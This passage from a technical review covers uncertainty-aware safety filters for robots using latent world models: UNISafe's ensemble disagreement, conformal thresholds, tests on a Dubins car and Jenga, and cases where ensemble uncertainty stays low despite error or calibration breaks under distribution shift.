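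Training several world models and comparing them would be more direct, but Seo and colleagues tried a version of this and found the uncertainty estimates less reliable than those from the separate ensemble. A world model learns its latent representation and its dynamics together, so the networks would have to predict a target that keeps changing during training. With the separate ensemble, a standard desktop computer can also evaluate a transition and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds. Seo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the ensemble's uncertainty estimate may be low where the world model's uncertainty is high.

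They measure disagreement by the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

$$
D(z,a) = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_{k} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx
$$

$H$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all $K$ predictions pooled together, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The second term averages the spread of each network's prediction, which gives the aleatoric part. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part. This entropy's integral has an exact formula for normal distributions, so the filter does not need to estimate it by random sampling.

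Take two networks that each predict a single number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and whose means are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The divergence is then

$$
D = \ln 2 - \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\big)
$$

It is zero if the means are equal. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, it is 0.69, almost its maximum of $\ln 2$. With $\sigma = 1$, the same gap between the means gives only 0.12, because the two distributions largely overlap. As with UPSi's certainty ratio, an ensemble that overestimates the noise will appear more certain than it should. With $K$ networks, the maximum is $\ln K$, or 1.61 for five networks and 2.30 for ten.

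### A threshold from familiar runs

Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on familiar data, using recorded runs kept out of training, because nobody can collect labelled examples of everything a robot has never seen. They score each run by the level of ensemble disagreement that all but a small share of its transitions stay below, then set the threshold at the conformal quantile of these scores. They don't use each run's highest disagreement because the ensemble's estimates are noisy, and a single spurious peak per run would raise the threshold so far that many unfamiliar transitions would pass.

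The Jenga test described below used 30 calibration runs and allowed an error rate of 10% both within runs and between them, so the threshold is the 28th smallest of the 30 scores. For a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its transitions fall below the threshold. A run of 300 steps could contain 30 false alarms and still meet this standard. With so few calibration runs, the 90% chance itself varies across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The Dubins car test used 500 runs and error rates of 5%.

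As with any threshold calibrated on familiar data, this guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Seo and colleagues also point out that the world model can be wrong about a transition that the detector treats as familiar. They say the guarantee covers only the detector, and they offer none for the filter as a whole.

### Counting the unfamiliar as failure

To make the filter avoid unfamiliar transitions, Seo and colleagues add the disagreement $u$ to the latent state and change the margin from which the safety value is calculated:

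$$
\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}
$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the failure classifier's margin, $\epsilon$ is the calibrated threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Suppose $\ell(z) = 0.8$, $\epsilon = 1.2$ and $\kappa = 1$. If the disagreement is 0.2, the margin remains 0.8. If it is 1.5, the margin is −0.3, and the transition counts as a failure even though the predicted state looks safe.

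The safety Bellman equation passes this penalty back to earlier states. If the world model predicts an escape that doesn't really exist, the fallback policy no longer steers towards it, provided the ensemble disagrees about that escape.

At runtime, UNISafe replaces the task policy's action if the disagreement about that action exceeds $\epsilon$ or if the safety value of the next state is too low. An ordinary uncertainty alarm checks only the first condition, so it may go off when the robot has no familiar option left.

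Seo and colleagues also propose that the robot halt and ask for human help if the disagreement about the fallback policy's action exceeds the threshold. When they changed the colour of the target block in Jenga, disagreement stayed low and the filter kept working. The robot halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. They present these as illustrations and give no success rates. Later tests found changes that UNISafe misses or that make it stall.

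### Tests on the Dubins car

In the first test, the car had to stay within 0.6 metres of a centre line. None of the 1,000 training drives left this strip, so the world model was trained without any examples of failure. With the calibrated threshold, the learned safety value correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the balanced accuracy to 0.71, because the filter then detected only 43% of unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 gave 0.90, with more false alarms but slightly better detection of unsafe states. Setting the threshold too high therefore did much more harm than setting it too low. An error of 0.3 is not large, since the divergence can reach 2.30 with ten networks. Conformal prediction had fixed only the false-alarm rate, so the high detection rate reflects how well this ensemble separates familiar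 from unfamiliar transitions.

Seo and colleagues also tried other measures of unfamiliarity, each with its own calibrated threshold. One estimated how common the predicted latent state was in the training data, without considering the action that led there. It classed 44% of unsafe states as safe, which fits the example of the vanishing car, where only the transition was unusual. A similar estimate for pairs of latent state and action recognised unsafe states well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92, but the fallback policy trained with it kept the car safe in only 77% of runs, compared with 97% for the Jensen-Rényi version.

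In the second test, the car had to avoid the grey disc, and the training data consisted of the 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. Adding the uncertainty constraint reduced the share of unsafe states classed as safe from 30% to 5%. The fallback policy kept the car safe for 82% of the 181 difficult starting states, up from 63%. Across all starting states from which escape was possible, the constraint made almost no difference (97% with it, 98% without) because most of them were easy.

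UNISafe's advantage over the plain latent filter disappeared once there were enough data. With no random drives, the plain filter had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 500, both reached 0.97.

The test also shows how the constraint can make a filter too cautious. A car that avoids the disc may drive out of the area covered by the training data. This is safe but unfamiliar, so the constraint would forbid it. Seo and colleagues therefore tracked the car's true position and dropped the penalty once the car was more than a metre from the centre along either axis. A robot that has only camera images could not make this exception, which supports Huriot and colleagues' objection that such constraints can keep robots out of harmless places.

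### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

A harder simulated test measures the downside of this caution. A robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 runs of a task policy and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts. A run is unfinished if time runs out before the robot succeeds or fails.

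| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with a density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

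UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy and had the highest success rate. To do so, it replaced five times as many actions as the plain latent filter, and the average run took 96 steps instead of 61.

The version based on total ensemble variance, which does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, had the lowest failure rate. But it left 28% of runs unfinished and succeeded less often than using no filter. Among the runs that finished, 25% failed, compared with 22% for standard UNISafe. Much of this version's low failure rate therefore came from preventing the robot from completing the task.

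How much a filter's caution hinders task completion also depends on the task policy. Seo and colleagues repeated the test with a policy that had learned by imitating 200 safe runs. It failed 44% of the time without a filter. The plain latent filter raised the failure rate to 51%, while UNISafe reduced it to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. When they also varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, 31% of runs with UNISafe failed and another 31% were unfinished, compared with 58% and 25% without a filter.

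They also tested whether a task policy could learn enough caution on its own. They trained one on recorded data and subtracted a penalty for ensemble disagreement from its reward. This policy still failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% of runs with varied blocks. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas the filter's threshold applies whatever the reward is.

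In the hardware test, a robot arm with two cameras had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data were 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs in which the arm never touched the tower. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe.

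This large difference is evidence that UNISafe can stop actions that would topple the tower. Every replayed sequence had failed, so the replays don't measure how often the filter would have blocked a good player. A person operating the arm by remote control could tilt and pull out blocks with the filter on, but the researchers did not measure how often it interrupted. The tower had the same layout throughout, and they say the model cannot reliably filter actions on entirely different layouts.

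### Caution that the latent state forces on a filter

Some false alarms arise not from unfamiliarity but because the encoder gives safe and dangerous situations similar latent states. Mootz and colleagues measure these with the cells of similar transitions described earlier. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, their measure, the overlap, is

$$
D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}
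$$

Suppose one cell contains 40 safe transitions and no hazards, a second contains 50 safe transitions and 1 hazard, and a third contains 10 safe transitions and 9 hazards. A filter that accepts or rejects each cell as a whole, and accepts no recorded hazard, must reject the second and third cells. It then rejects 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.6. The single hazard in the second cell causes 50 of the 60 false alarms.

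In their simulated maze, Mootz and colleagues divided 96,000 transitions into 900 cells. The overlap was 96–97% for the world model's own latent state, 94–96% for a world model also trained with safety labels, and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. These figures depend on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%, so the measure is useful for comparing encoders at one resolution but means little on its own. A trained classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell, which is why the calibrated filters compared earlier rejected only 16–32% of safe actions.

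To find out why the encoders differed, the researchers created 600 pairs of scenes identical except for the position of a block. The proposed action was hazardous in one scene of each pair and safe in the other. The filter using the world model's own latent state separated none of the pairs, although the block was visible in the images. Training the world model with safety labels raised the share separated to only 10%, while the separate encoder reached 86%. A limit on ensemble disagreement would not help with these pairs, because disagreement is also calculated from the latent state and the action.

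Missing information explains only part of the difference in false alarms. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the true positions of the ball and the block, it rejected 26% of safe actions, more than the 16% for the separate encoder. The false alarm rate evidently also depends on how easily a small classifier can use the information.

Their conformal bound limits missed hazards, the opposite error to the one UNISafe's bound limits. They also prove a bound for the whole filter, with braking as its fallback policy and a permitted miss rate of 2%. If the ball can still brake safely, the chance that the filter leads it into a state where it can't is at most 2% per step. Braking never takes the ball from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one, so this can happen only when the filter accepts a hazardous action. The bound applies to hazards like those in the calibration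 data, which came from random actions. The researchers leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work.

They then used a planner to steer the ball to a goal with each filter in place. The first two columns below cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from the goal, and the last two cover all 150.

| Information used by the filter | Goal reached | Stopped before the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
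|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True positions and speeds | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's own latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels as well | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder's latent state | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate-encoder filter, the robot reached as many goals as it did with the planner alone, and collisions fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other two latent filters had even fewer collisions, but the robot reached only about half as many goals. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they show that two filters with the same permitted miss rate can differ greatly in how often they let the robot reach its goals.

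### Choosing among several filters

UNISafe becomes more cautious when its ensemble disagrees. By contrast, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* describes a filter that needs only one member of its ensemble to predict safety. The researchers trained five safety values, each with its own fallback policy, for a simulated car overtaking another vehicle while a third comes the other way. The filters use ten numbers describing the vehicles' positions and speeds and the car's heading, not camera images.

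Each filter is calibrated by running its fallback policy from 10,000 simulated states and recording how far the learned value $V_j$ exceeds the safety actually achieved. The conformal quantile of these errors is the filter's correction $q_j$. The ensemble accepts the task policy's action if at least one corrected value $V_j - q_j$ is positive at the next state. Otherwise, the fallback policy with the highest corrected value takes over.

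Taking the highest of five corrected values weakens the calibration guarantee. With an error rate of 6%, each value is a valid lower bound with a probability of at least 94%. But the highest value may be the one that is wrong, and the separate calibrations guarantee only that all five are valid with a probability of at least 70% ($1 - 5 \times 0.06$).

In 50 simulated runs, the car collided or left the road 46% of the time without a filter. With single filters, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%, and with the ensemble it was 4%, or two runs. The ensemble was no safer than its best member, but an engineer using it would not need to know in advance which member was best.

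The worst filter had the largest correction, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best, so its fallback policy took over too often. The researchers think this is why it performed badly. They had trained the fallback policies mostly in states where the task policy was about to become unsafe, and taking over early put them in states that were rare in training. The extra caution may therefore have caused crashes as well as delay.

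Calibrating with one switching rule and deploying with another also breaks the assumption that the calibration and deployment data are exchangeable. The researchers therefore run the finished filter in simulation and count the failures. From two failures in 50 runs, they estimate that the probability of a safe run is about 94%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

In *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) combined filters built on different pretrained vision networks. On a dataset of driving accidents, these ensembles distinguished safe from unsafe states and controls more accurately than their individual members did.

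### Predicting failure without intervening

Replacing an action is the most intrusive response to a predicted hazard. A system can instead report a probability of failure and leave the decision to a person or another controller. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) use recent camera images to predict how likely a simulated racing car is to be on the track a given number of steps later, and they make the same kind of prediction for a cart balancing a pole.

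Neural networks tend to give overconfident probabilities, so Mao and colleagues first adjust these probabilities using held-out data. For one predictor looking 100 steps ahead, this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities from 0.187 to 0.013. They then group predictions of similar probability, repeatedly draw random samples from each group, and compare each sample's mean prediction with the share of its cases that were actually safe. The conformal quantile of these differences is the group's error bound. If the prediction is 80% and the bound is 4 percentage points, the system reports a range of 76–84%.

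With a target of 95%, the bounds covered the true errors 97.7% of the time for the racing car and 95.9% for the cart. The average bound was 9 percentage points for the car and 4 for the cart. The guarantee applies to the average over a group of cases, not to the accuracy of the probability for any one image. The researchers resampled their test data so that half of the cases were unsafe, so the probabilities may be wrong where unsafe cases are rarer.

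Looking further ahead with a world model made the bounds much wider. For the racing car, the average bound for a predictor that first forecast future latent states grew from 3 percentage points at 20 steps to 41 at 200. Predictors that went straight from past images to a probability stayed below 4 points. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, report the opposite ranking for long horizons with newer network designs. The better method therefore seems to depend on the quality of the world model.

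Another option is to raise an alarm when a run starts to look abnormal. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* tests this on a two-armed robot that a technician steers remotely to plug cables into data centre equipment. A world model trained only on successful runs predicts a distribution for the next latent state, and the distribution's average standard deviation is the uncertainty score. Because there is only one model, the score does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

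The detector's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 15% and tested on seven successful and nine failed runs, with results averaged over 32 ways of dividing the successful runs between calibration and testing. The detector classified 92.0% of runs correctly, compared with 89.3% for the next best method, which has about 20 times as many trainable parameters. Accuracy varied between divisions by more than 6 percentage points overall and by 17 points for successful runs alone, so the test is too small to show which method is better. Like this detector, *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures in longer tasks from a world model's predicted latent states, relies on calibration runs that match those in use to control false alarms.

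In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, while the grippers still visibly held it. But the score also rose during three grasp attempts that the operator stopped without any failure. The researchers explain that such attempts are only a small part of the training data. A filter that replaced actions whenever this score was high could therefore interrupt the robot as it reached for the cable.

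## When do uncertainty estimates stay low although the model is wrong?

Needless caution costs a robot time, but a low uncertainty score for a wrong prediction can let a hazard through without any warning.

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its members disagree, so it misses errors that they share. The members start from different random weights, but they usually have the same training data, architecture and training objective, which can lead them to the same mistake. In UNISafe they also share an encoder, and Seo and colleagues argue that world models are becoming too large to train several complete copies.

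### Agreement on a wrong answer

In the first UPSi example, five ensemble members made predictions with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of only 0.005. Now suppose the true expected next state is $y = 1.5$. The members' average squared error splits into two parts:

$$
\frac1E\sum_i(\mu_i-y)^2 = (\bar\mu-y)^2 + \frac1E\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2
$$

The first part, 0.25, is the squared bias, which is the error the members share. The second, 0.005, is their disagreement. Disagreement makes up only about 2% of the error, and it would be the same if the true value were 1.0. Adding more members improves the estimate of the variance but does not reveal the bias.

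Bias also inflates the noise estimate. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that a network which learns the noise from its own errors counts systematic error as noise. If the real noise variance is 0.04 and the prediction is biased by 0.5, the network learns a noise variance of 0.04 + 0.5² = 0.29. UPSi's certainty ratio then rises from 0.89 to 0.98, so its guarantee has to assume that bias is negligible wherever the members agree.

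Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a curve with one input. The curve oscillates quickly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. Regularisation, which steers training towards simpler functions, kept the ensemble from fitting the oscillations. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was still low, and its estimate of the noise was far too high.

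Jiménez and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of 20 freshly generated datasets. The predictions varied more than an ordinary ensemble of ten suggested, because the members of an ordinary ensemble all see the same data. An ensemble can therefore underestimate even the part of the error that varies. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) states a related impossibility theorem, that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model cannot encode its bias, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally.

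Some of the clearest measurements of how much error models share come from language models. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the error variance. Zerhoudi then used seven of the countries to estimate the bias for each answer, and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19 to 13 percentage points, but disagreement between the models did not change, because subtracting the same number from every prediction does not affect their spread.

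Other comparisons of language models also found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so improving an ensemble's members may not make their disagreement a better warning of error. These percentages don't carry over to a robot's world model, but they show that most of an ensemble's error can be shared among its members.

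Conformal prediction accounts for a bias shared by all ensemble members only if its score measures actual prediction error. If an engineer calibrates on the distance between predicted and observed states, a shared error of 0.5 appears in the scores and widens the bound. UNISafe calibrates on disagreement between members, so its threshold does not reflect the shared bias.

### Imagined runs that drift back to familiar states

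Uncertainty can also stay low when the model predicts many steps ahead. At each step, an ensemble measures whether the next transition is familiar, given the current imagined state. If that state has drifted away from the real one, uncertainty may be low because the transition is familiar, even though the transition has nothing to do with what the robot will experience.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* on the type of world model that UNISafe uses. It comes from Dreamer, a family of algorithms that learn a world model from images and train a policy on trajectories that the model predicts. Two of the researchers also worked on UPSi. The team used four simulated tasks, in which a cart swings up a pole, a cheetah and a walker run, and a one-legged robot hops. For each task, they trained the model with five random seeds, then repeated everything with a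 second version of the latent state. Each trained model had an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state.

In each trained model's runs, the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement served as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. The model then generated ten imagined sequences of 50 steps from each start, with the policy choosing actions based on the imagined states. To measure the true error, the latent states were translated into body positions and the same actions were replayed in the simulator.

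The error grew along the imagined sequences from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the sequences from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level, while the predicted body moved further from the real one. When the model received a real image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

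The model also systematically predicted higher rewards for its imagined sequences than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions of the latent space represent successful behaviour, because a trained policy mostly succeeds in these tasks.

The proposed cause is an attractor effect, in which the learned dynamics pull imagined states towards regions with plenty of training data. Suppose a robot is 4 units from familiar states and stays there. The world model wrongly predicts that this distance halves at each step, and the ensemble's disagreement is a tenth of the imagined distance. After three steps, the imagined distance is 0.5 and the disagreement has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05, but the error has grown from 0 to 3.5.

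The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It consists of two-dimensional plots of latent states from the best training run for each task, in which sequences from unfamiliar starts join the main flow of familiar ones. Berger and colleagues call these results observations, not definitive findings, and leave formally describing the mechanism to future work. The selection of starts may also explain part of the fall in disagreement, because states picked for their extreme scores tend to have less extreme successors even without an attractor. This selection effect would not explain why the error keeps growing, or why disagreement fails to rise from familiar starts.

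Disagreement has been a better indicator of error in ensembles that predict physical states, such as joint angles and speeds. Berger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which disagreement in such models tracked the accumulated error. In their own comparison, in *Biased Dreams*, an ensemble of this type became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state of a simulated cheetah. Its errors carried the prediction out of the region covered by data, where members tend to disagree. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two models differed in more than the kind of state they predicted. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which disagreement about physical states stays above zero outside the training data.

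In a latent safety filter, the effect of drift depends on where the filter uses the ensemble. A check on the task policy's next action starts from a latent state that a real camera image has just corrected, so little drift can have built up. The filter learns the safety value from imagined sequences, so drift can affect it more. If these sequences drift towards familiar and successful states, the value will be too high, and a penalty on ensemble disagreement won't correct it. Short sequences like those of Nakamura and colleagues limit the drift. Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter, so the size of this effect is unknown.

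### Other world models

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) provides a partial independent check. Five predictors shared one pretrained image encoder and forecast a simulated cheetah's movements five steps ahead. When the actions came from a trained task policy, disagreement among the predictors ranked their errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 none). With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The predicted states moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the combined result did not meet the criteria Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor effect.

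In two other types of world model, disagreement remained informative, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42, so the drift does not occur in all latent models, at least over five steps. Vakalis also tried to fix the problem by adding a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for the first type of model but slightly worsened it for the other two.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report stronger results for a larger model. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. One signal measures how much the model's prediction of the next state varies with the random noise used to generate it. After they corrected for the amount of movement in the scene, all three signals had an absolute rank correlation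 of about 0.80 with prediction quality.

These sequences came from tasks on which the model had trained, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. For unfamiliar tasks, Hansen and Wang describe an error that resembles the attractor effect but happens before any prediction. Given an unseen maze, the encoder and decoder may reproduce it with the walls of a maze from the training data. An ensemble that receives only the latent state would then be predicting from a familiar maze. Another of their signals can detect this error. It decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the difference between the two latent states. This signal averaged 3.9 on ten unseen tasks, and 1.0 after they trained the model on 50 runs of human play per task.

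### Disagreement in large networks

Ensembles became a standard choice because they did relatively well in tests on classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared many methods on data that differed increasingly from the training data. Ensembles stayed better calibrated than most alternatives, but even the best method's calibration deteriorated as the shift grew.

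The advantage may not hold in larger networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calculates that if single networks disagree with a variance of 0.32, the averages of independent groups of four disagree with a variance of only 0.08. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way, so several wide networks will agree more than several narrow ones, even on unfamiliar inputs.

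Experiments are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. As the networks got wider, their accuracy stayed about the same but their predictions disagreed less, including on pictures of clothing and house numbers. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that, for a simple class of models, a large ensemble makes the same predictions as one very wide model.

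A filter can stay safe when ensemble disagreement shrinks, as long as wrong predictions still score higher than correct ones. If a wider network halves every score, the conformal threshold halves too, and the filter makes the same decisions. In Kirsch's digit test, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, although an earlier study found the opposite for a dataset of colour photographs. The drift in *Biased Dreams* is worse for a filter because sequences with large errors get the same scores as familiar ones, so no threshold can separate them.

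Ways of building an ensemble with less compute tend to make its members more alike. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to reach similar solutions and lack the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) finds that an ensemble whose members share most of their weights behaves almost like a single network, with low epistemic uncertainty. Even full ensembles do not help everywhere. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles of networks that process graphs gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than single networks did, compared with about 20% in classic image tests. Using ten members instead of five made almost no difference, and the gains were no larger under distribution shift.

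### Video models that learn to predict their own errors

A model can also learn from its past errors how likely it is to be wrong. This training compares predictions with what really happened, so a bias that every ensemble member would share still counts as an error. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models that generate video of what a robot will see if it takes given actions.

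The C³ method adds a small network, called a probe, that reads the video model's internal features. For each small piece of the latent video, the probe outputs the probability $q$ that the error is below a chosen limit. One version trains the probe with the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the error was below the limit and 0 if not. The average penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the true probability. For example, if the error is below the limit for 70% of similar pieces, an output of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while an output of 1 gives 0.30.

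Mei and colleagues tested C³ on Bridge and DROID, two large datasets of real robot arms handling objects. On DROID, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share of accurate pieces was 0.07. They then recorded 50 new runs on a real arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or decorations on the gripper. On these runs, the gap was about 0.10, even though the generated videos were visibly worse. Learned uncertainty estimates therefore don't always fail on unfamiliar inputs.

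Even a calibrated estimate may be bad at finding errors. If 90% of the pieces are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify any errors. The correlation between C³'s confidence and the actual error, which would be −1 for a perfect ranking, was −0.37 for the version with a fixed error limit, −0.17 for the one with an adjustable limit, and −0.15 on DROID. For comparison, Mei and colleagues generated several videos from the same model and used their variance as the uncertainty. Its correlation with the error was 0.42, slightly stronger than C³'s −0.36 in that test, but generating several videos takes much more computation.

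The 50 runs mostly changed how the scene looked. The towels and toys on the gripper, for instance, did not noticeably alter how the arm moved, so the test provides little evidence about changes in dynamics, such as a road that becomes slippery. In a test described in the next section, disagreement did not increase when the dynamics changed in this way. Mei and colleagues also state that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution and that C³ may lose track of uncertain areas in long videos. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the same restriction for existing methods in general. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the probe to a robot video model with 2.3 billion parameters and a new set of tasks. To do so, they first trained the probe on 6,248 recordings from those tasks.

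### What would reconcile the findings

The positive and negative results come from different tests. Mei and colleagues used recorded actions and averaged over small pieces of video, most of which had small errors. Hansen and Wang tested predictions 24 frames ahead on familiar tasks. Berger and colleagues ran a policy on imagined states for 50 steps, which gives errors more time to build up and lets the policy respond to situations that exist only in the model. Uncertainty estimates may therefore be informative over short sequences that start from real images, but stop tracking the error as imagination continues.

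Researchers could settle much of this by having a single world model predict 50 steps from unfamiliar starts, and recording both the ensemble's disagreement and the output of a probe trained on the errors of similarly long sequences. If only the probe's uncertainty rose with the true error, the fault would lie in using disagreement. If neither rose, it would lie in the latent state, as Berger and colleagues suspect. They expect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve the problem. They may be right because once a predicted state is the same as one from a familiar run, nothing calculated from that state alone can reveal that the real robot is somewhere else.

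A filter can get the missing information from its sensors. Cao and Bansal's filter checks its predictions against new camera images, so it also reacts to errors that all models in an ensemble would share. It can react only after the first wrong prediction, so the filter helps when the model's mistakes become visible while the robot can still avoid the harm.

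## Can calibration survive a change in the world?

A threshold set by conformal prediction has the guaranteed error rate only if new cases resemble those used for calibration. A robot's surroundings can change after calibration, for instance when a floor gets wet or a camera's images start arriving late. The prediction errors then grow, but the threshold stays the same. Statisticians have calculated how much such a change can reduce coverage and have developed methods to recover some of it. Two recent latent safety filters use one of these methods, which adjusts the threshold while the system runs.

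### How much coverage a change can cost

The loss of coverage depends on how far the new distribution of scores is from the old one. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. Coverage is the probability that the new score is at or below the threshold, so if every calibration score comes from one distribution and the new score comes from another at distance $d$, coverage falls by at most $d$.

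Suppose a world model's distance predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The threshold for 95% coverage is 0.39 metres. If the floor becomes slippery and the standard deviation rises to 0.3 metres, coverage falls to 81%. The total variation distance between the old and new errors is 0.19, so the bound would have allowed coverage as low as 76%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound, in which every calibration case may have its own distribution. For independent cases it is

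$$
\text{coverage} \ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\frac{2}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i
$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of the $i$-th calibration case and the new case. The factor of 2, which the simpler argument did not need, comes from a proof that swaps the new case with each old one in turn.

The distances can be measured between scores instead of raw data, which matters a lot for a robot with cameras. Repainting a warehouse may change the images so much that the distance between the old and new sets is close to 1. But if the model's prediction errors stay the same, the distance between the scores is zero and coverage does not drop.

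The bound helps explain why conformal thresholds often still work after small changes. Engineers can rarely use it to certify a filter, because they don't know the distance until they have data from the new conditions. Barber and colleagues add that the bound is meaningless when the distance is large. It also doesn't show whether coverage will rise or fall. Coverage falls when outcomes become more variable and rises when they become less variable, which makes the filter more cautious than it needs to be.

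For gradual change, one recommended method gives recent cases more weight, for example by multiplying each case's weight by $\rho = 0.99$ at every time step. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to the target. If nothing has changed, fixed weights do not reduce coverage, but they do reduce the amount of usable data. With $\rho = 0.99$, even an endless record counts as fewer than 99 cases, so the method cannot give a finite threshold for an error rate of 1% or less. After an abrupt change, 69 new cases must arrive before they carry half of the weight.

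### Reweighting for known changes

Sometimes engineers know how the new conditions differ from the old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, treat the case in which some situations become more common and others rarer, but each situation still leads to the same outcomes as before. They weight each calibration case by the density ratio

$$
w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}
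$$

which compares how common the input $x$ is under the new and old conditions. The threshold is then the smallest calibration score for which the cases at or below it hold at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, where the total includes the weight of the new case. With the correct ratio, this restores the full guarantee.

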